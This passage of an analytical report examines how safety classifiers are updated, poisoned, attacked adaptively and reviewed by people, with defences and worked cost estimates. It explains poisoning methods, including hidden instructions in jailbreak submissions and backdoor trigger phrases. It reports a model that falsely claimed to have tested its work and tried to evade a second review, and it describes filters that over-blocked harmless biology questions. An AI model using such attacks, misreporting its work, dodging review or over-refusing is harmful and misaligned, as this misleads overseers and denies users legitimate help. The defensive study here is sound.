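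An operator who rents a classifier may not know when there is an update to test. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) documented this problem with Perspective, which scores text for toxicity, in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023, they rescored a public collection of about 100,000 prompts that Perspective had scored in 2020 or earlier. The number of prompts above the usual threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

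The scores don't show whether that was an improvement. The newer version may have stopped flagging harmless prompts, started missing harmful ones, or both, and finding out would require human labels.

Scores could also change within months. HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models partly by the toxicity of their output, had been running for about six months when the researchers rescored its results. On its main toxicity measure, 13 of the 37 models had new scores and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd although its text was the same. Jigsaw ran a mailing list for announcements but told users it couldn't notify them of every update.

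Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and score it again whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the older results need rescoring too. An operator could run a similar check every day, and a change in the control scores should trigger the full regression test. A few dozen texts may be enough to detect a full retraining if the operator compares scores, since retraining is likely to shift most of them slightly. Comparing only verdicts is much less sensitive. If an update changes one verdict in 1,000, a control set of 50 texts has about a 5% chance of including a text whose verdict changed.

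*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. It criticises Jigsaw for retraining the model without a public record of changes or a way to keep using an earlier version. Customers could use a regression test to detect that something had broken, but they could not return to the old version.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to a replacement. After that, nobody will be able to run a new control set through Perspective or check an old score. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so a customer choosing a replacement can at least compare its scores with Perspective's on those texts.

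## Can attackers steer an update or get around it?

Regression tests cover only cases that somebody collected in advance. Attackers can search for mistakes outside those cases, and some can influence the classifier's next version before anyone tests it.

An operator faces three risks. Attackers can corrupt the examples or reports that an update learns from (poisoning). Once the update is live, they can search for inputs that get past it. If they can compare the old and new versions, they may also work out what the operator changed.

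### The with-and-without test

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) warned that attackers may exploit a learning system's ability to adapt. Spam filters are an early example, because a filter that retrains every week on incoming mail learns partly from messages that spammers wrote. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, which classifies mail by its words, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They assumed that attackers could send mail but not change its label, so every attack message entered the training data correctly marked as spam. The attack messages were full of ordinary words, which the filter then learned to associate with spam. When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

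The researchers' main defence measures the effect of each message before the filter trains on it:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing mail for training, and 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Run both filters on the 50 test messages and compare their mistakes.
4. Repeat this for five random draws and average the difference.
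5. Reject the new message if it makes the filter significantly worse.

The training set is tiny so that one message can have a visible effect. In a small preliminary test, the method caught every attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in the test, the filter recognized at least 6.8 fewer on average after an attack message was added, and at most 4.4 fewer after ordinary spam was added. An operator therefore has to set the rejection limit between those two figures, rather than reject every message that lowers accuracy.

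The method failed against attacks aimed at one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the target's words, an attacker could change the verdict on 60% of targets. The test couldn't detect these attacks because its 50 messages didn't include the target.

Retraining a large classifier for every report would be too expensive, so its operator would have to test a whole batch of reports, reject it if accuracy falls, and perhaps split it to find the cause. But a small attack can go unnoticed in a batch. If the batch corrects 30 mistakes and introduces ten new ones in one subject, overall accuracy rises and the batch passes. A separate limit on new mistakes in each subject would catch those ten, provided the test set covers that subject.

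### Real jailbreaks that carry poison

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) attacked the rapid-response method of Peng and colleagues, in which a language model writes variants of a new jailbreak and the classifier trains on them. The attacker could submit jailbreaks but couldn't change the harmless examples or the labels. Each poisoned submission was a working jailbreak, so it passed the operator's check. It also contained hidden instructions that made the variant-writing model produce harmless prompts, which entered the training data labelled as jailbreaks.

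Eighteen submissions were enough to poison 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples. In one experiment, the updated classifier blocked every test question formatted as HTML, but fewer than 2% of questions in any other format. If 1% of an operator's traffic were in HTML, the overall over-block rate would rise by only one or two points. RCV's acceptance gate allows a rise of five, so it would accept the update. Other poisoned classifiers missed up to 96% of harmful prompts that contained a feature the attacker had chosen. A regression set would reveal this only if it included that feature.

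Huang and colleagues tested two defences. The first, a language model that screened submissions, missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 through, or about 75 with the kind that was hardest to detect. The second defence, removing the hidden instructions and keeping the rest, worked poorly. In 35% of the detected cases nothing was left, and in 56% traces of the attack remained.

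The other defence replaced the variant-writing model with one trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. This cut over-blocking of legal questions from 98% to zero. However, the attack was fixed in advance, and the researchers expect attackers who adapt to do better. The defence also protects only one route, since poisoning still worked when the researchers put corrupted examples directly into the training data.

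Checking the generated examples may be a better safeguard, because a person can easily recognise harmless questions labelled as jailbreaks. Eighteen submissions would yield about 54 bad examples among 3,000 supposed jailbreaks. A reviewer who read 240 of the 3,000 at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one bad example. SESG's automatic label checks might also catch many of them.

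### How many corrupted examples are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study, planted backdoors in language models, which change a model's behaviour when a secret trigger appears in the input. Success depended mainly on the number of corrupted training examples, not their share of the data, so a large training set did little to dilute the poison. Anthropic, which took part in the study, reports that 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the backdoor in the 250-document result only made models produce gibberish, and that 100 documents were generally too few.

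Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that the same pattern holds for safety classifiers. They trained classifiers for biological harms on about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples. In each case, about 32 harmful examples, labelled harmless and marked with a secret phrase, were enough. Two other experiments show how much the number can vary:

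| Target | Corrupted examples needed |
|---|---|
| Classifier for biological harms | About 32 at every training-set size |
| Anthropic's internal classifier | 32 worked on 67 of 100 test items, and 128 on all 100 |
| AI agent that secretly calls a tool | None worked below 750, and success was common from about 1,000 |

The last row comes from *SilentCall* (2026), which also found that the number of corrupted examples mattered more than their share of the data. Its backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 corrupted examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. The number needed therefore seems to depend on what the attacker wants the model to do, and a yes-or-no classifier may be easy to attack.

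Bowers and colleagues assumed the attacker was an insider, or a misaligned AI, with permission to change the training data. Most outsiders can't add examples with false labels so easily. The poisoned classifiers in the study often became weaker against attacks that resembled the trigger, which might alert testers, but adding some correctly labelled examples often prevented this weakness. The researchers measured it with fixed sets of attacks, so people actively attacking the classifier might have noticed more.

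Reading a random sample of the training data is a poor way to find so few bad examples. With 32 bad examples in 33,000, a sample of 240 has about a 21% chance of containing one. To raise that to 95%, reviewers would have to read about 2,950 examples, which would take 25 hours at 30 seconds each. It would be quicker to have an independent model label all 33,000 and have reviewers read only the examples where its labels differ from the existing ones. If its labels differed on 1% of the good examples and all 32 bad ones, reviewers would have about 360 examples to read, which would take three hours. However, the secret phrase might make that model mislabel the bad examples too, especially if the phrase reads like an instruction.

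The researchers suggest restricting access to the training data, but if fewer people can read it, fewer can notice a planted example. An operator could restrict who may change the data, still let a larger group read it, and log who made each change.

### Ten reports from one group

Attackers can also poison a classifier with false complaints. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, treats data poisoning as one of the main threats to classifiers. Bursztein reports that the form he sees most often is "model skewing", in which attackers try to shift the boundary between what a classifier accepts and what it rejects.

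LiSA performed well when the researchers flipped 20% of its reported labels, but they flipped each label independently. If each report has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that five reports on one subject are all wrong is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Five people working together can produce five matching false reports whenever they like. Among 1,000 reports, that is an error rate of only 0.5%, but five uncontradicted reports are enough to activate a broad rule in LiSA.

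LiSA's formula counts each supporting report as separate evidence. If one group submits ten reports repeating the same claim, the operator has about as much evidence as from one report, but the lower bound on the rule's reliability rises from 0.22 to 0.76. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reports in live use may be correlated or systematically wrong, which their simulations did not test.

Statisticians have a standard correction for related reports:

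effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of reports and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones. The correction works for reports from customers who share an employer or read the same news story. It is less useful against attackers who hide their connection, because the operator can't estimate ρ.

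Attackers might also influence a policy through ordinary traffic. When Uber sees legitimate requests that an agent's allowlist doesn't cover, it adds them to the list. The threat model in *Persona Guardrail* describes users who try to get messages past the guardrail, but not users who send many borderline requests to try to change the list. Uber's independent review is the main protection against that.

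### Limits, records and human confirmation

Limiting how much each source can contribute is the most direct defense against coordinated reports. If each source could contribute only one jailbreak, the attacker in *Rapid Poison* would need 18 sources instead of one. That would be an obstacle if each source had to be a paying company, but not if free accounts counted as sources. For a rule that affects everyone, an operator could require support from several established accounts with no visible connection, but the classifier would then learn more slowly from honest new users.

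A provenance record lists the reports or examples behind each change. It helps the operator find and undo the damage from poisoning, though it doesn't prevent it. LiSA stores the identifiers of the reports behind each broad rule. But for a new rule, it lists every report from that day, so one false report casts doubt on all the rules written that evening. A more useful record would link each rule to only the reports that support it, and each report to its source.

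Human confirmation can stop a false report that would pass any formula. For example, an attacker could easily send SESG the 30 similar conversations needed to alert the security team, but would still have to persuade the team that they show a new kind of harm. Ming and colleagues list customer feedback as another source of threats, so the team also needs to consider who benefits from a complaint. A reviewer who checks only whether a jailbreak is real would approve every submission in *Rapid Poison*.

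| Defence | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| With-and-without test | Poison that does broad damage | Misses subjects outside the test set |
| Screening of submissions | Known kinds of hidden instruction | Attackers can adapt to it |
| Limit per source | Groups with few accounts | Cheap or stolen accounts |
| Provenance record | Damage found later | Doesn't prevent the damage |
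| Human confirmation | False claims about a threat | Real threats with hidden contents |
| Restricted editing of data | Insiders | Doesn't stop outsiders' submissions |

For an operator that learns from public reports, the best first defences seem to be a limit per source and a check of the resulting rules or examples, since neither depends on recognising the attack in advance.

### Testing the update against a new attack

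Even an update learned from clean data can look better than it is. The operator usually chooses a threat because the old classifier failed on it, so the old score is bound to be low. The new classifier trains on examples of the same threat, so its score is likely to be high. SESG's rise from 24.6 to 99.0 on false territorial claims shows that the update fixed the reported problem, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier will catch what attackers try next.

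*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading fixed tests can be. It covers 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, most with reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Spotlighting, which Enmo also uses, and a related method let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but over 95% once a program refined the attacks against them.

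This is strong evidence against relying on a fixed list of attacks. The defences may still be useful, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers a great deal of computing power and did not measure how hard each defence was to break. An operator may be satisfied with an update that makes attacks slower and more expensive.

To find out whether a classifier withstands attack, the tester needs to know how it works, receive its verdicts, and change the attack in response. The tester should also try several methods. Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 people, and checked successful attacks by hand in case the scoring was wrong. The human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks shown for comparison succeeded in none.

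*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a useful design for repeated tests. Its adaptive attackers get up to ten rounds of feedback from each defence. In a separate test, they reuse attacks developed against another system. An operator could adapt this to test a patched classifier in three ways:

| Attacks used | What a low success rate shows |
|---|---|
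| Those that prompted the update | The update fixed the known failures |
| New ones developed against the old version | The fix extends to related attacks |
| New ones developed against the new version | The new version is hard to break within the tester's budget |

A reported attack success rate must come with the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. Suppose an update cuts the success rate of each attempt from 20% to 2%. If attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries now succeeds 18% of the time instead of 89%, but one with 200 tries still succeeds 98% of the time. Real attackers may need fewer tries because they learn from their failures.

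Anthropic's bug bounties come close to the last row of the table, because people attacked successive versions of its classifiers and could adjust to each one. But the questions and rewards changed between campaigns. A better comparison would give similar teams the same questions, time and rewards for both versions. It would also set both classifiers to the same over-block rate, since an update could otherwise appear more robust just because it blocks more of everything.

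### What two versions reveal together

A software security patch can expose the flaw it repairs. Attackers compare the program before and after, find the changed code, and attack customers who haven't installed the patch.

Similarly, anyone who has both versions of a classifier can run them on the same items and collect the disagreement set, as a reviewer would. The newly allowed items are the most useful to an attacker. In the earlier example, 40% of the newly allowed items in the reviewer's sample were violations. An attacker can also learn from the newly blocked items which tricks the operator has discovered, then abandon those and keep using the rest.

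An attacker can easily compare versions of an open-weight classifier because old copies stay in circulation. With a hosted classifier, the attacker has to save the old verdicts and submit the same items again after the update. Customers can detect an unannounced update by running a control set every day, and this would work just as well for an attacker, especially one who can see scores as well as verdicts.

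None of the experiments in this section measures how much attackers gain from such comparisons, but making the comparisons harder conflicts with keeping updates reviewable. A small update with one purpose is easier for a reviewer to understand, and its disagreement set may be easier for an attacker to understand too. Combining several updates would obscure the differences, but the operator would also have more trouble finding the cause of a new mistake.

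Operators can also take less burdensome precautions. They can return only a verdict to users who don't need scores, and watch for accounts that submit the same material before and after each update. During a gradual release, they can keep each account on one version, so that an attacker needs several accounts to compare the two. They should keep snapshots available for rollback and testing, but need not make them public.

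### Publishing rules and change logs

If the operator publishes every rule and every change, attackers don't need to compare versions. But keeping them secret makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a classifier is fair or has gotten worse. With a public change log, Perspective's users could have known when to recheck their old scores.

Another argument for openness comes from security researchers, who normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to Kerckhoffs in 1883. Attackers can learn a lot from a classifier's answers, so an operator shouldn't count on its rules staying secret. Anthropic made a related argument when it published its poisoning results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, the company believes disclosure helps defenders overall because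 they can recheck their data and trained models.

Evidence also suggests that inside information helps attackers. In the spam experiments, attacks on a particular message worked better when the attacker could guess more of its words. Uber's results assume an attacker who can't see the guardrail's internal instructions, so they don't show how well the guardrail would work if the company published its lists. An attacker who could read Enmo's text patterns would know which spellings to avoid, though disguised spellings got past the patterns even without that knowledge.

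To measure how much publication helps attackers, the operator could give two groups of attackers the same time and number of attempts, show only one group the policy and change log, and compare their success. The operator could repeat the test while also showing that group the exact text patterns, since these may help attackers much more than a general description of the policy.

Until an operator has such results, it makes sense to publish the policy in plain language, the date and reason for each change, and the miss and over-block rates before and after. The operator can withhold exact thresholds, text patterns and hidden test cases from the public but let independent auditors inspect them. It can also delay publishing details of an attack until the fix is in place. Similarly, before publishing *Rapid Poison*, Huang and colleagues told those they thought the attack might affect and received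 approval to release the work.

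## Can human reviewers keep up, and what do they catch?

A published change log helps only if somebody has time to check it. Reviewers inside the company are also short of time, and the systems described so far involve them at different points. Uber requires a person to approve every new policy before it takes effect. Sangfor has people confirm that a threat is real, then leaves most of the round to software. AdaptiveGuard has neither step, so a person could only check its updates afterwards.

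### Before, during or after

| When a person acts | Example | Time before the update takes effect | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every activation | Uber | As long as the operator is willing to keep the old policy | A bad edit |
| Confirms the trigger | SESG | About 2 hours, near the start of a 16-hour or 24-hour round | A false or mistaken report |
| Audits afterwards | AdaptiveGuard, with an audit added | None, since training takes about 0.6 seconds | Further harm from a bad update |

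When people confirm only the trigger, each SESG round takes two hours of human work. Software then spends about five hours generating examples, three checking them and six training the model. The 14 threats that SESG closed took about 28 hours of human work, while the manual process would have taken between 560 and 1,260. Ming and colleagues say the pace now depends on how quickly threats appear and pass release review, so that review may still cause some delay.

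Winder and colleagues report that platforms frequently audit their live classifiers by comparing the results with human labels, to make sure the models still perform adequately. But platforms find mistakes this way only after the mistakes have affected people.

Reviewing first has a cost too, because the old classifier keeps making the mistakes that the update would fix. Suppose an update would stop 2,000 missed violations a day and approval takes one day. Waiting costs about 2,000 misses. Suppose also that one update in ten has a fault that wrongly blocks 20,000 posts a day, that an audit would take five days to find it, and that a reviewer would catch half of these faults in advance. On average, review then prevents this many wrongful blocks per update:

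0.1 × 0.5 × 20,000 × 5 = 5,000

If a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, the review is worth the delay. If monitoring would find the fault within a day, review prevents only 1,000 wrongful blocks, and the operator does better to release the update and audit it afterward. One miss by a filter against weapons instructions could matter more than thousands of wrongful blocks, so even a short delay to a fix may be too long.

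An operator could estimate most of these numbers from its own logs. The exception is the share of faults that reviewers catch.

### What reviewers are known to catch

No published experiment appears to have measured how many harmful classifier updates reviewers stop when sound updates are mixed in. The closest evidence comes from other fields.

Programmers have reviewed one another's changes for decades. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change altered 24 lines, most changes had a single reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. Routine review can evidently be quick when changes are small.

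Human reviewers may miss many bugs. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mäntylä and Lassenius found that about three quarters of the defects reviewers identified had no visible effect on how the software worked. Most of these made the code harder to understand or maintain. Reviewers of a written policy may likewise be better at spotting a confusing clause than the wrong verdicts it will cause. They also have a harder job than programmers, who can often work out what a line of code will do.

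*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that investigates failures in Meta's computing infrastructure and can propose changes to its own diagnostic instructions after an incident. Software replays past incidents with the old and new instructions, and the owner of the instructions then approves, revises or rejects the change. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them.

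An approval rate doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose an owner rejects ten of 100 proposals, for an approval rate of 90%. If only those ten were bad, the owner caught every bad proposal. If 20 were bad and the owner rejected only two of them, the owner missed 18 and also turned down eight good ones. Ghosh and colleagues are cautious about the approval rate and say their results don't establish that the updates improve future investigations. To show that, they would need to compare the old and new instructions on later incidents that weren't used to write or test the changes.

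An operator could test its reviewers by mixing deliberately faulty updates with real ones, while making sure the faulty ones can't go live. If reviewers caught 16 of 20 faulty updates, their catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92%. The operator should also count the sound updates they rejected, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

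### Knowledge that isn't in the records

People can also supply information that the software doesn't have. *RoboRSI* (2026), which describes a robot system that revises its own procedures, classified 53 events that led to a revision and found that four needed knowledge the system couldn't get from its records. In one, a wrapper had fallen beside a bin, and the operator decided that this counted as a failure and that a person had to reset the scene. These cases were rare, but software may have no way to recognise them in advance.

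A classifier's operator faces similar decisions about what counts as a mistake. Uber's researchers ran an extra test for *Persona Guardrail* using messages that combined a legitimate request with a malicious or irrelevant one. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. Its over-block rate was 3.6% if such messages should be blocked and 17.1% if they should be allowed. The verdicts were identical in both cases, so testing can't settle which rate is right, and someone has to decide whether the policy should block such messages.

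Reviewers may also trust the software too much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events when it failed to flag them, and sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Students without the aid did better at monitoring. A reviewer who first sees passed tests and an AI's recommendation to approve could make similar mistakes.

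A simple precaution is to have reviewers label sampled items before they see any verdicts. Ghosh and colleagues did something similar when they checked an AI judge. They had two experts score a sample of investigations without seeing the judge's scores, then compared the results.

### What a reviewer should receive

At Meta, the owner of a set of instructions sees the edit, the evidence for it, the replay results and any cases that got worse. Someone reviewing a classifier needs all of these, plus a sample of changed verdicts and a tested way to restore the old version.

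A system separate from the program that proposes an edit should run the tests and record who wrote the change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one case in which Mythos 5 claimed to have tested work from end to end when it hadn't, and another in which it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

Here is an invented record for a one-clause change to a platform's policy on threats:

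| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Edit | Adds "Allow posts that quote a threat in order to report or condemn it" |
| Reason | 41 successful appeals in one month from people who had quoted threats |
| Examples behind it | The 41 posts, from 38 accounts, each paired with a similar post that makes a real threat |
| Settled cases | No failures in 600 |
| Known threats | Of 300 cases, the new version breaks four and fixes one |
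| Acceptance gate | Must rule out a loss of more than two points on known threats |
| Changed verdicts | In one day's million posts, 1,200 newly allowed and 60 newly blocked |
| Noise | Rerunning the old version changes about 50 verdicts in each direction |
| Labelled sample, newly allowed | Of 200 posts, 170 acceptable and 30 violations |
| Labelled sample, newly blocked | Of all 60 posts, 35 acceptable and 25 violations |
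| Way back | Previous policy text and exact model, restored successfully in a trial |

The clause does much of what its author wanted. The sample suggests it corrects about 1,020 wrongful blocks a day and adds about 180 misses (95% range roughly 130 to 240). An exception like this shouldn't cause new blocks, and the edit probably didn't cause most of the 60 that appeared, since about 50 were expected from noise.

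The update should still wait. On known threats, the net loss is three cases in 300, or one percentage point. The 95% range runs from half a point better to 2.5 points worse, so the true loss could exceed the two-point limit.

Suppose the reviewer then reads the 30 sampled violations and finds that 22 of them quote a threat and go on to endorse it. The reviewer could send the edit back with the clause "unless the post also endorses the threat" added. The reviewer could not have worked out that wording from the totals alone. The operator should then test the new clause on fresh posts.

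Labelling these 260 posts at 30 seconds each takes two hours and ten minutes. Reading the record takes another 20 minutes, which brings the review to two and a half hours, so one person could review about three updates a day. Weekly updates would be easy to review. Hourly retraining would require 60 hours of review a day, or eight people working seven and a half hours each.

Winder and colleagues estimated that the largest platforms produce about a thousand new models a day. Reviewing them all in full would take more than 300 people. A platform of that size would have to rely on automatic tests to approve most routine retraining, and keep full reviews for policy changes and a random sample of the rest. Reviewing ten updates a day would take 25 hours of reviewers' time. It would miss most individual faults, but over time it would show how often the automatic tests pass a bad update.

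Uber removes or masks details in the content it keeps for refining its policies, and deletes that content after a set period. After that, an auditor could read the counts in the record but not check the labels. If the law allows it, an operator could keep masked examples longer for major changes than for routine ones.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users, auditors and regulators some of this information. It doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve each classifier update. Its main duties on moderation are:

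- Article 14 requires services to explain their moderation tools in their terms, including the use of algorithms and human review, and to tell users about significant changes to those terms.
- Article 15 requires regular public reports on automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Small companies are generally exempt.
- Article 17 requires a service that hosts content to give users reasons when it restricts their posts, and to disclose whether it used automation.
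- Article 20 gives users of online platforms a way to complain. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which can't be based solely on automation.
- Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks every year, and before they deploy functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
- Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

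The last two duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services must consider their moderation systems, among other factors, in their risk assessments. Routine retraining seems unlikely to have a "critical impact", but replacing the whole moderation system might. The company makes that judgment first, and auditors or regulators may challenge it later.

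A platform that updates its classifier weekly would make about 52 changes between annual audits, so the auditor depends on the company's records. The Act requires the largest services to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years, and its introductory text gives data from algorithm tests as an example. A reviewer's record for each major change would help meet that duty and give the auditor something specific to check.

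The Act is mainly about services that carry or store other people's content, so it doesn't clearly cover the filters inside a chatbot. Users of those filters may depend on what the developer chooses to disclose.

### A filter that users couldn't see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several new safeguards. If a request touched on restricted biology or cybersecurity, the system visibly switched to a less capable model. Fable 5 would still answer requests about building frontier language models, but less effectively. Anthropic wrote in the original system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It estimated that these hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

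Researchers objected immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports fears that hidden restrictions would disrupt academic testing and public-interest research. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard had weakened the answer.

Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the release. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could aim invisible ones more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. A spokesperson also warned Fortune that users might now see more false positives.

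Anthropic's original reasoning had some merit, since visible refusals help attackers search for a way through, but hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes. The day after the release, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the biology filter switched him to the weaker model. He could see the switch and report it, and the same question later got a normal answer. If the hidden safeguard had made a similar mistake, he would probably have seen only a bad answer. An operator counting complaints would find very few about a hidden filter, however often it was wrong.

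The system card had disclosed that the safeguard existed, so outsiders could object to the policy within hours, but they could not tell when it affected a particular answer. Their main objection was to the secrecy. A test of the filter's accuracy would not have revealed this objection, because it would have applied even if every verdict had been correct.

Under the revised system, Anthropic's apps switch to an Opus model and tell the user which model answered. Its programming interface blocks requests by default and gives a category of reason in the response. The system card's changelog for 11 June lists the sections Anthropic changed, but the new version replaced the original description, so comparing the two requires an old copy or a quotation like Willison's.

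Making the restriction visible didn't satisfy everyone. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a leading lab worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let others have it (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology questions then triggered a switch to a weaker model about 85% less often.

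Outsiders can read why and how Anthropic made this change, but the main text of the announcement doesn't include a miss rate. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. If the old version blocked 1,000 biology requests, the new one would block about 150 on the same traffic. A reviewer would want to know how many of the roughly 850 newly allowed requests were harmful. Anthropic could have an independent auditor check them and publish the rate.

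Anthropic's support page says the biology classifier changed on 6 August on its own services, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow, so for a time customers could get different verdicts from the same model depending on where they used it. Customers could at least use the notice to decide when to rerun their tests.
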